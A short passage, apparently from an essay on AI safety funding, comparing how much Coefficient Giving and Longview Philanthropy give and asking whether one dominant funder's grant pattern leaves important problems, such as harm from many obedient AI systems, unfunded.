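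*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) makes the broader complaint that one funder, Coefficient Giving, gives substantially more to AI safety than any other, usually at least ten times as much. Longview Philanthropy comes closer than that. It directed over $60 million in 2025, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), about a sixth of Coefficient Giving's $351 million. A small donor can leave diversification to other funders, but in AI safety the other money comes largely from Coefficient Giving, so it is hard for anyone else to fund what it overlooks.

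It isn't possible to tell from the published record how much of the pattern comes from convenience, because an organisation that believed misalignment was the main danger would make many of the same grants. The two explanations would lead to different grants mainly on important problems that few known people work on. Tsimerman's institute, which is meant to bring leading mathematicians into the field, is evidence that Coefficient Giving will sometimes pay to recruit new people when it lacks them. Nobody seems to have funded work on harm from many obedient systems at that scale.
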